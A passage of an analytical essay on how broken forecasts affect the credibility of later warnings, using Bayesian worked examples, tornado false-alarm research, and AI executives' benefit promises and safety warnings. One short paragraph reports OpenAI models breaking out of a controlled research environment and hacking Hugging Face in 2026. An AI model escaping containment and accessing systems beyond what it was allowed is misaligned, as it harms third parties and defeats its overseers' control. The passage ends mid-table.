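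The chance that the speaker is reliable and the forecast fails is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance that the speaker is unreliable and the forecast fails is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. After the forecast fails, the chance that the speaker is reliable therefore falls from 60% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%.

Suppose the other kind is a promoter and the warning comes before the forecast has failed. If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it is not real, the chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10.3, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of about 1.15 to 1, or a 53% chance of danger. The table repeats the calculation for the other cases.

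| | Promoter, before the broken forecast | Promoter, after | Exaggerator, before | Exaggerator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the speaker is reliable | 60% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 0.66 | 0.464 | 0.92 | 0.936 |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.42 | 0.682 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10.3 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance of danger after the warning | 53% | 60% | 20% | 13% |

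If the speaker is either reliable or a promoter, a broken forecast raises the chance of danger after a warning from 53% to 60%. If the speaker is either reliable or an exaggerator, a broken forecast lowers that chance from 20% to 13%. A warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 when it comes from a reliable speaker, 30 from a promoter and about 1.06 from an exaggerator. Each broken forecast moves the combined ratio away from 9 and towards the promoter's or exaggerator's ratio.

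A warning is also evidence about whether the speaker is reliable. In this example, a reliable speaker warns 18% of the time, a promoter about 4% and an exaggerator about 90%. After the broken forecast, the audience thinks the speaker is only 27% likely to be reliable. Hearing a warning raises that to 63% if the alternative is a promoter, and lowers it to 7% if the alternative is an exaggerator.

Broken promises do not often help later warnings. Audiences usually suspect a mixture of promoters and exaggerators, and exaggerators warn so often that their effect outweighs the promoters'. If half the unreliable speakers are of each kind, a broken forecast lowers the chance of danger after a warning from 27% to 18%. With these numbers, about 97% of the unreliable speakers would have to be promoters for a broken forecast to leave a warning's force unchanged. An audience should therefore give a warning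 extra weight after a broken forecast only if it is nearly certain that the speaker gains nothing from alarm. People could be fairly sure of that with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had reactors to license, but less sure with an agency whose research budget grows after a frightening earthquake.

A broken forecast makes a speaker's silence or safety assurance less reassuring, whether or not it weakens the speaker's warnings. When a speaker who may be a promoter gives no warning, the audience puts the probability of danger at 3.9% before the broken forecast and 5.8% after it. The estimate rises because the speaker now seems more likely to be a promoter, and a promoter would often keep quiet about a real danger.

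### How much the miss reveals

The fall from 60% to 27% depends on the assumption that reliable speakers' forecasts seldom fail. But honest managers of large projects may miss most of their target dates. If a reliable speaker's forecast had a 0.6 chance of failing instead of 0.2, a broken forecast would lower the chance that the speaker is reliable from 60% to only 53%. In the exaggerator case, the chance of danger after a warning would then fall from 20% to 18%, a drop hardly anyone would notice.

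Proof of a lie is far stronger evidence of unreliability than a broken forecast. Suppose a leaked memo shows that the managers never believed their own date. If such a memo would turn up for 1% of reliable speakers and 40% of the others, the chance that the speaker is reliable drops to under 4%. A warning then raises the chance of danger from 10% to only 11% in the exaggerator case, but to 73% in the promoter case.

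The most charitable explanation of a broken forecast is that the speaker is honest but bad at forecasting. Such a *poor forecaster* might warn with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If listeners suspect a poor forecaster instead of a promoter or an exaggerator, a broken forecast still lowers their estimate of the chance of danger after a warning from 38% to 30%.

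But competence is largely specific to a task, so someone who forecasts benefits badly may still judge dangers well. Such a speaker is as likely to warn as a reliable one, with a probability of 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't. The broken forecast should then make no difference to the warning, and the chance of danger is 50% either way. How much the two skills overlap will differ between institutions. Seismologists who were wrong about predicting earthquakes used much of the same knowledge to estimate the 30-year odds. A space agency's budget office and its safety engineers have much less knowledge in common.

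A broken forecast is sometimes evidence about the danger too, not only about the speaker as in the example. A fusion plant that nobody has managed to build cannot leak tritium, so a missed date should lower a neighbour's fear of a leak, regardless of anyone's honesty.

### Speakers who plan ahead

Unlike the speakers in the example, who have fixed habits, real institutions know that people are judging them and can adjust. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studied a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can learn which only from what the adviser does, so an enemy benefits from giving accurate advice on small matters to build a reputation, then lying once when the stakes are high enough.

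In the worked example, a kept forecast raises the chance that the speaker is reliable from 60% to 86%. In Sobel's setting, a run of kept promises on minor matters raises it less, because an enemy would have kept them too. Advisers in his setting also know the truth, so one caught in a lie loses their reputation entirely. Benefit forecasts fail for many reasons other than lying, so a broken forecast should usually reduce an institution's credibility without eliminating it.

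Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analysed experts who want people to think them well informed. They found that when an audience judges experts by comparing their reports with what happens, the experts typically do not want to report exactly what they know, and can credibly communicate only part of it. A missed forecast may therefore do harm even before the audience hears a later warning, by making the agency hesitate to issue a surprising one, since a second miss would hurt its reputation more than the first.

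Some laboratory evidence suggests that people will give up money to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up joint ventures in which a leader had private information about the likely return and could advise followers to invest. Investing often benefited the leader more than the followers. Leaders sometimes held back advice that would probably have made them money, apparently so that followers would believe them later.

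### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

Nearly all the field research on how warnings lose credibility concerns false alarms. A false alarm is a failed warning, so it bears on the next warning from the same source much more directly than a broken benefit forecast does. If people keep responding to sirens that usually turn out to be false alarms, an agency's delay in finishing a reactor should not stop them from listening to its radiation alerts, unless the delay has made them doubt its honesty.

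The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. Over a five-year period, 74% of its warnings were false, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). This share of warnings that are false, the *false-alarm ratio*, is different from *f* in the example, which is the chance of a warning when there is no danger. Because tornadoes are rare, even a very good forecaster can issue mostly false alarms. Forecasters warn of about seven tornadoes in ten. Suppose a tornado has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking an area on a stormy day, and forecasters issue a warning on 1 in 500 stormy days when no tornado strikes it. Then 74% of warnings are false, but the chance of a tornado is still about 260 times higher after a warning, 26% instead of 0.1%, so sheltering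 is worthwhile for anyone who can do it in a few minutes.

That arithmetic may explain why researchers have often found no effect. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods in which false alarms did not change how people saw later warnings or responded to them.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, reached a different conclusion from casualty records. Up to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, other things being equal. A ratio one standard deviation higher, roughly an area's typical distance from the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter could not tell from the records whether the victims had ignored a warning, so the link to disbelief is an inference.

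To study actual behaviour, Trainor and colleagues telephoned people between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, and asked what they had done. In the 804 completed interviews, people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Their estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds that someone took any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

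But people's impressions of the false-alarm rate did not predict what they did. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings were false in most of the areas. If residents act on a record of failure without being aware of it, they are not reasoning as the worked example assumes. There is also statistical reason to doubt the result, because with 17 events the ratio took at most 17 values, and any other difference between those counties could have produced it. Only 11% of the numbers called led to an interview.

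Four surveys with a much larger combined sample found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed 4,162 adults online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched them to their counties' warning records. On average, these people guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 88%. Neither the true figure nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would predict.

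When asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Their strongest feeling when a tornado did not come was relief. These answers are people's predictions about themselves, and they probably overstate how well people would respond. Respondents were also matched only roughly to county warning records. About 30% lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, often because there had been few warnings, and such noisy figures could hide a modest effect. The two projects suggest that false alarms weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat or not at all. Neither found a collapse like the one in the fable.

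Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, came much closer to a collapse. In July 2020 a siren and loudspeaker announced that the dam upstream had failed and told everyone to leave. Residents fled into a traffic jam, and one woman waited in her driveway for the water. A crew had set off the alarm by accident. Seven more false alarms followed in the next four years, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

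Carnation differs from tornado country in two ways. Its false alarms had nothing to do with any real threat, since a crew set off the first by accident and the warning system was faulty, so each one was evidence that the siren was no guide to danger. Responding to the siren was also expensive. A person should act when the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a flood would cost a family $10,000 more if it stayed. If leaving costs $1,500, the family should leave when it estimates the chance of a flood at 20% and stay when it estimates 13%, the figures from the exaggerator case. If leaving costs $1,200, it should leave in both cases. A loss of credibility therefore changes behaviour only for people near their threshold, and people in tornado country, who need only walk to the basement, are seldom near it.

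### False alarms in the laboratory

Experimenters find cry-wolf effects more easily than field researchers do. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported in 1984 that when he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them, each cancellation made the next threat less credible. In *Check or reject?* (2025), von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues had people carry a fire-warning app for two weeks. Among the 265 who used it in the first of two studies, false alarms lowered trust in the app and the intention to keep using it. People in such studies pay close attention to the alarms because they have little else to attend to.

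Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues compared the effects of false alarms and missed events in an online experiment, which Nautilus also describes. People received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts tended to miss bad seasons spent more, whatever the forecast, because they had stopped believing the safe ones. The worked example implies that people should discount a promoter's safety assurances in the same way. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) also found, in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, that both kinds of error reduced Americans' trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond.

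The wording of a warning also seems to affect how much a false alarm damages trust. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested warnings about winter weather. Lim and colleagues report that lowering the share of false alarms in these tests did not significantly change compliance. But *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that gave a probability. Someone told that there is a 30% chance of a freeze has no reason to feel misled when the weather stays mild.

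*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a recent paper, gives a similar reason for describing alerts as signs of raised risk and not as predictions. It also contrasts false alarms with failures to warn. In 1976 officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, but the feared eruption never came. Later judgments held that the evacuation was right, while failures to warn of eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

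### Advisers who were confident and wrong

When a benefit forecast fails, the person who made it has often sounded certain, which is usually not true of false alarms. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which the main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. Students found the sure witness more believable, as Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. But in half the transcripts the witness made a mistake about when a thief had left a room, and in those, students found the sure witness less believable.

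In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something else they did that day, and then they favoured the hesitant one. This is one of the closer laboratory parallels to a broken promise followed by a warning, because the error concerned something other than the disputed testimony. Tenney and her colleagues think that people infer how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts and use that to judge the rest of the testimony.

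The reason for the error also seems to matter. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether witnesses were justified in believing what they said. By that standard, an unlucky forecast should damage a speaker's credibility less than an overclaim. Judging speakers this way takes mental effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults trusted badly calibrated informants less, but children of five and six did not, and adults used information about calibration less well when they had another task to do at the same time.

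Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured how people used advice as well as how they rated the adviser. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each person had an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Some were right five times in a row and others were wrong all five times. The table shows the average credibility rating out of five.

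| | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% confident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Advisers who were confident and wrong got the lowest ratings, but confidence made no significant difference to how far people moved their own guesses towards the advice. People moved 84% of the way towards advisers with a good record and 54% of the way towards advisers with a bad one. If credibility means how far a speaker changes people's beliefs, the advisers lost credibility for being wrong, but not significantly more for having been confident. Many listeners still followed an adviser they rated poorly, and they had some reason to, since they believed the adviser had seen a better photograph. Similarly, people who tell pollsters they distrust an agency may still heed its warnings because it has instruments they lack.

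A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether they could check the adviser's record. People who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one, regardless of who was right. Others could give up one of their lottery tickets to get feedback. Only 44% ever did, and they did so less often when the adviser sounded sure. So people penalized overclaiming only when the record was free and obvious, which it rarely is for a forecast about something fifteen years away.

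All these advisers had nothing to gain from their errors. A much older experiment is closer to the promoter case. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's views on how much power prosecutors should have. Readers had good reason to doubt his honesty, but he persuaded many of them when he argued against his own interest, for more power, and hardly any when he argued for less. The worked example treats a promoter who warns in the same way, though the readers in the experiment had no broken forecast to consider.

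### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1993 paper, *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In a study he described, 103 college students imagined 45 news events about a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

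Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are more visible, since an accident has a date and a place while years of safe running do not. People also give bad events more weight, and distrust leads them to avoid the contact that might correct it. But his evidence consisted of students' guesses about their own reactions, and the good and bad events were not of equal size, since hiding a leak is a serious offence while passing an inspection is expected of any power plant.

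Probability can explain this asymmetry without assuming bias. The leaked memo in the earlier example would turn up for 1% of reliable speakers and 40% of unreliable ones, so finding one divides the odds that the speaker is reliable by 40. Finding a clean file multiplies those odds by only 0.99 / 0.6, or 1.65, because most unreliable speakers would also have one. A speaker would therefore need eight clean files to make up for one bad memo. For missed dates, with the chances of 0.2 and 0.8 used earlier, a broken forecast divides the odds by four and a kept one multiplies them by four, so one success makes up for one failure. On this reasoning, trust should fall much faster than it rises when honesty is in doubt, and at about the same rate when only competence is. Haesevoets and colleagues found something similar in their puzzle experiment, in which repayment restored trust in a partner who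 had lacked skill but not in one who had lied.

People's prior beliefs also matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys that tested Slovic's principle with news about nuclear power and the food supply. Both the kind of news and people's existing trust in the industry influenced how they took it. Different starting beliefs are enough to produce some of this effect. If two listeners draw the correct conclusion from the same broken forecast, one who began 90% sure that the speaker was reliable ends up 69% sure, while one who began 30% sure ends up at about 10%.

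Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, drew on fifty years of research to conclude that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. A missed date can be evidence about a speaker's knowledge or honesty, but hardly about similarity. People may therefore keep trusting an institution they regard as their own after a broken promise that would end their trust in an unfamiliar one.

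## AI companies' benefit promises and the reception of their safety warnings

Executives at the leading AI companies forecast both great benefits and great dangers, sometimes in the same interview. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, has published a long essay on each. The dates set for some of the industry's promises have passed, so listeners can check those promises against results before deciding how seriously to take the warnings.

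### Promises and results

The table labels each forecast as either capability (what AI systems can do) or benefit (what people get from them). Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, worked at both Google and the University of Toronto when he made his forecast.

| Who and when | Forecast | Kind | Due | State in December 2026 |
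|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | Capability | 2021, or 2026 at most | Broken for 2021; AI now does well on some kinds of scan |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly, in "a few thousand days" | Capability | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | Benefit | Five to ten years after "powerful AI", so 2031 at the earliest | Not yet due |
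| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may materially change companies' output | Benefit | End of 2025 | Mostly broken outside software |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | Benefit | End of 2025 | Broken; he moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Capability | September 2025 | Met at a few AI companies, broken for the software industry |
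| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | Capability | March 2026 | Met for some engineers at those companies |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | An end to disease, perhaps | Benefit | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that can work out new insights | Capability | End of 2026 | Met |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | Benefit | November 2036 | Not yet due |

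Apart from Hinton's, the capability forecasts have been largely accurate. Altman's forecast of new insights came true in mathematics, where AI systems solved famous problems that had been open for decades. Amodei made his coding forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations and did not specify whose code he meant. In January 2026, a Fortune headline reported that top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code. Programmers elsewhere mostly still wrote a good deal by hand, so Amodei's forecasts were right for Anthropic but too early for most programmers.

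Benefits have come more slowly. In February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that about 70% of firms in a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Some customers clearly find AI useful, because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July. The Chinese journalist 辰辰 (2026), in *治好癌症，大家就会相信AI？*, points out that those sales show businesses paying for help with code and documents. The companies had promised benefits that ordinary people would notice in their own lives.

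The medical promises are the hardest to check. Altman said at the White House in January 2025 that people would see diseases cured at an unprecedented rate, but he gave no date, so nobody can show that the forecast has failed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine made with ChatGPT's help. The Argument, a magazine, found that ChatGPT neither made the drug nor cured the dog, though it helped the owner find the right people and machines.

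AI gained some of the capability Hinton predicted in radiology, but his larger forecast was wrong. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and that hospitals should stop training them. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic now employs about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

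Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals have mostly used AI to speed up the work. *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a Mayo radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Gans, an economist who was there when Hinton made the prediction, calls it extraordinarily poor on its face, but distinguishes it from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice could have done more harm, because hospitals that followed it would now be short of doctors.

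### The exchange of August 2026

In mid-August 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI adviser, called this hubristic. He repeated his charge that Amodei frightens the government into writing rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which economists call regulatory capture.

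Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Communities across the United States were opposing data centres, and Baker feared that this hostility would hurt the companies and make the country lose its lead. According to 辰辰, Baker expected the opponents to use clips of Amodei's warnings in their advertisements. He wanted Amodei to speak more positively about his industry.

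Anthropic's head of communications called the story about the only private company "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei, who rarely uses social media, replied at length on X on 15 August, but Sacks noticed that he never directly addressed the remark Baker had attributed to Amodei. Amodei said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the largest developers and favoured smaller ones, and that many of the rules it had backed exempted companies below a certain size. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but said this was because of the amount of computing it needs. He also supported a regulator like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

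Amodei agreed that the public disliked AI but disagreed that warnings had caused it. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought ordinary people had been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI was only the latest reason. He ruled out an advertising campaign because talk of curing cancer had become a cliché and "most people think it is deceptive", whereas "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." The most accurate criticism of AI companies, he wrote, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

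He hoped for "early glimmers" within months and far bigger results in later years. Until then he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks. He thought this honesty would harm public trust no more than ignoring the risks would, and perhaps less.

In reply to this argument, Angel Brodin, who works on applied AI at OpenAI, said that drug companies deliver advances all the time yet remain among the least trusted businesses. Brodin added that people would also judge AI companies by their prices, lobbying and secrecy, and by who shared in the gains and who ended up with the power, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the only way forward was AI that was "widely available, shared, and open". Anthropic has never released its leading models for anyone to download.

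The biologist Keith Robison criticized the promise that AI would cure most diseases in five to ten years as magical thinking and cruel to patients. He argued that proving a treatment is safe and effective takes years, even if a computer proposes it quickly.

Brodin's example is a good objection to the idea that results are enough to make the public like a company. Vaccines and antibiotics have saved enormous numbers of lives, and people still resent the companies that sell them, often because of prices and past concealment. But people can still believe a company they dislike. If a drug company announces that one of its pills damages the heart, most patients will stop taking it. Brodin and Amodei were arguing about whether the public would come to like AI companies, which is a separate question from whether people would believe their warnings.

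Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI and wrote that it was surprising that so much of the talk from AI developers was "so filled with doom" (Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*). Altman then criticised AI leaders who promise too much. The New World, a British magazine, took him to mean Amodei and poked fun at the complaint coming from him.

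### A bolder promise in November

Amodei's restraint lasted less than three months. On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares ahead of its stock-market listing, and in the video for investors he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), he added that a company that got the risks right would be the one society trusted to build the benefits. In their letter to the same investors, the founders were more careful, writing that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" these and other diseases.

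Amodei's 2024 essay had been more careful too. Its timeline began only when "powerful AI" arrived, and Shimabukuro (2026) notes that it allowed for animal experiments and clinical trials that software cannot skip. It also set a different goal for each disease, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out. In the video, he stated one outcome for all four diseases, with a deadline and no explicit condition.

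Doctors and drug makers objected within a day or two. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the timetable impossible. So did the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is optimistic about AI in medicine. David Ricks, who runs the drug maker Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" because testing treatments on people takes so long. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects their replies, including one from an anonymous account that put the median time from first human test to US approval at ten years for the 20 most recently approved drugs. At that pace, a drug would already have to be in human trials to reach patients by November 2036. AI could greatly shorten the search for a drug without shortening this period much, so the forecast was an overclaim when Amodei made it. He was also promising to end four groups of diseases in less time than the National Cancer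 Institute's director had allowed in 2003 for ending deaths from cancer alone.

Commentators have seen both extravagant promises and dire warnings as threats to trust in AI companies. Alheli Picazo, a writer whom Marcus quotes, said that every fantastical promise strengthened the case against trusting AI executives or their product. In the blog post *Disease relics*, the software developer Reece (2026) found Amodei's argument compelling but feared that too much "doom and gloom" would leave people trusting no AI company at all. The philosopher Megan Fritts thought the promises and warnings went together, and described AI leaders as running a doomsday cult and a healing cult at the same time.

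### Warnings as advertising

Fritts's charge predates the video. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* argued in 2023 that alarm about AI came from much the same people as the hype, and that both kept them in the news. When Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a CNN (2025) columnist was equally sceptical and pointed out that he stood to profit from the technology. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Amodei has had to answer critics who call such warnings "doom marketing", including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use.

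On this theory, AI companies exaggerate their products' benefits and dangers because both make the products sound powerful, so their warnings carry almost no information. A company that says its model could help a terrorist is also saying that the model is very capable, which may impress a customer choosing between models.

Whether safety warnings help an AI company depends partly on who hears them. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk has reassured engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who take it as a sign of diligence, but puts off the general public. She compares this with airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds passengers of crashes. A warning could then be profitable for Anthropic but hurt the rest of the industry,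 which would explain the irritation of Baker and Huang.

Baker's complaint counts against the idea that the warnings are simply a sales technique. If warnings help to stop data centres, they threaten the computing power that every AI company needs, including Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture is also weaker than it sounds if the proposed rules exempt small developers. It is stronger against rules that would restrict large models anyone can download, because those models compete directly with Anthropic's.

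Amodei's father died in 2006 of a disease that became curable a few years later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. 辰辰 identifies it as hepatitis C. This is a reason to think Amodei means what he says about medicine, and perhaps a reason why he is too optimistic about it. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* that a director suggested a public campaign about benefits such as drug discovery early in 2026, and Amodei refused. Someone who exaggerates benefits should have welcomed the idea, although the November video is evidence on the other side.

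The critics also have financial interests. Huang sells the chips, and Baker invests in technology companies. When they call the warnings overblown, they are giving a safety assurance, which people should discount as they would any other promoter's.

### False alarms and GPT-2

Critics who talk of false alarms usually begin with GPT-2, an OpenAI program that continued any text a user typed in. In February 2019 the company published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the paper describing GPT-2.

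When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it warned of possible misuse and said it was not sure the decision was right. The harms it listed became common a few years later, when people had much stronger models. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but early about programs of its kind. OpenAI itself also reported the absence of misuse, which a company exaggerating the danger would have had little reason to do. The publicity probably helped OpenAI all the same, and most people remember only that it called a harmless program dangerous.

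Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, told a conference panel in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because people kept seeing new systems released without catastrophe. Many of the warnings he had in mind were not failed forecasts. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2043. Calls to regulate models above a certain size are not forecasts of disaster either, although a reader who sees several of them come and go may reasonably lump them in with such forecasts.

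The warnings about jobs have been tested more firmly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in April 2026 that people had predicted "extreme things" that "haven't come to fruition". Angelo (2026) quotes him alongside March figures showing that American employers added 178,000 jobs and unemployment fell to 4.3%. Amodei's forecast of job losses runs to 2030, so it has not failed yet, but he has toned it down and now describes AI as multiplying what workers can do. Ma (2025) reports that Hinton expected AI to be able to "replace many other jobs" during 2026. Ma's later article notes that Altman also changed his message about jobs, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. That timing makes the warnings look more like promotion than exaggeration.

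For years safety researchers had warned that AI systems might escape the environments meant to contain them, and in 2026 that warning came true on a small scale. Kahn reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Any tally of false alarms should also count this warning as correct.

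### Warnings that cost the speaker

A warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. Readers in the 1966 experiment on a convicted criminal's views seem to have understood this. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views and that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

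People who resign from AI companies are hard to class as promoters, because they no longer sell the product. Some of them could be exaggerating, since a dramatic resignation brings fame, but Hinton was already famous for the work he was warning about.

A company can also act on its warnings at its own expense. OpenAI's two-week pause delayed products that it would have liked to sell, and a sceptic has to suppose that the company would accept that delay for publicity. Publishing an essay about risk costs much less. The cost is therefore a rough guide to how seriously a company takes its own warning, though outsiders seldom know what a delay costs.

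Broken promises about safety count differently from broken promises about cures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported in 2024 that it had never received close to that amount. Tech Brew lists the pledge under "Safety on paper only". OpenAI controlled its own computers, so it could not blame difficult science, as a company that promised a cure could. Someone who sees this as a promoter's behaviour should trust the company's safety assurances less and, oddly, its warnings slightly more.

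### Forecasters with a good record

As a journalist in 2015, Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective charity and came away worried that its members were wasting their efforts on a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was plainly wrong and now trusts the people who forecast powerful AI and its dangers much more than he did. He still doubts many of their predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but he listens to them. Matthews now works for a grant-maker that funds many of these people, which gives him some reason to think well of them.

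Better evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, which asked volunteers around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI a year later. Of the 421 people who answered, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the group's median one-year forecasts with what happened.

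| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
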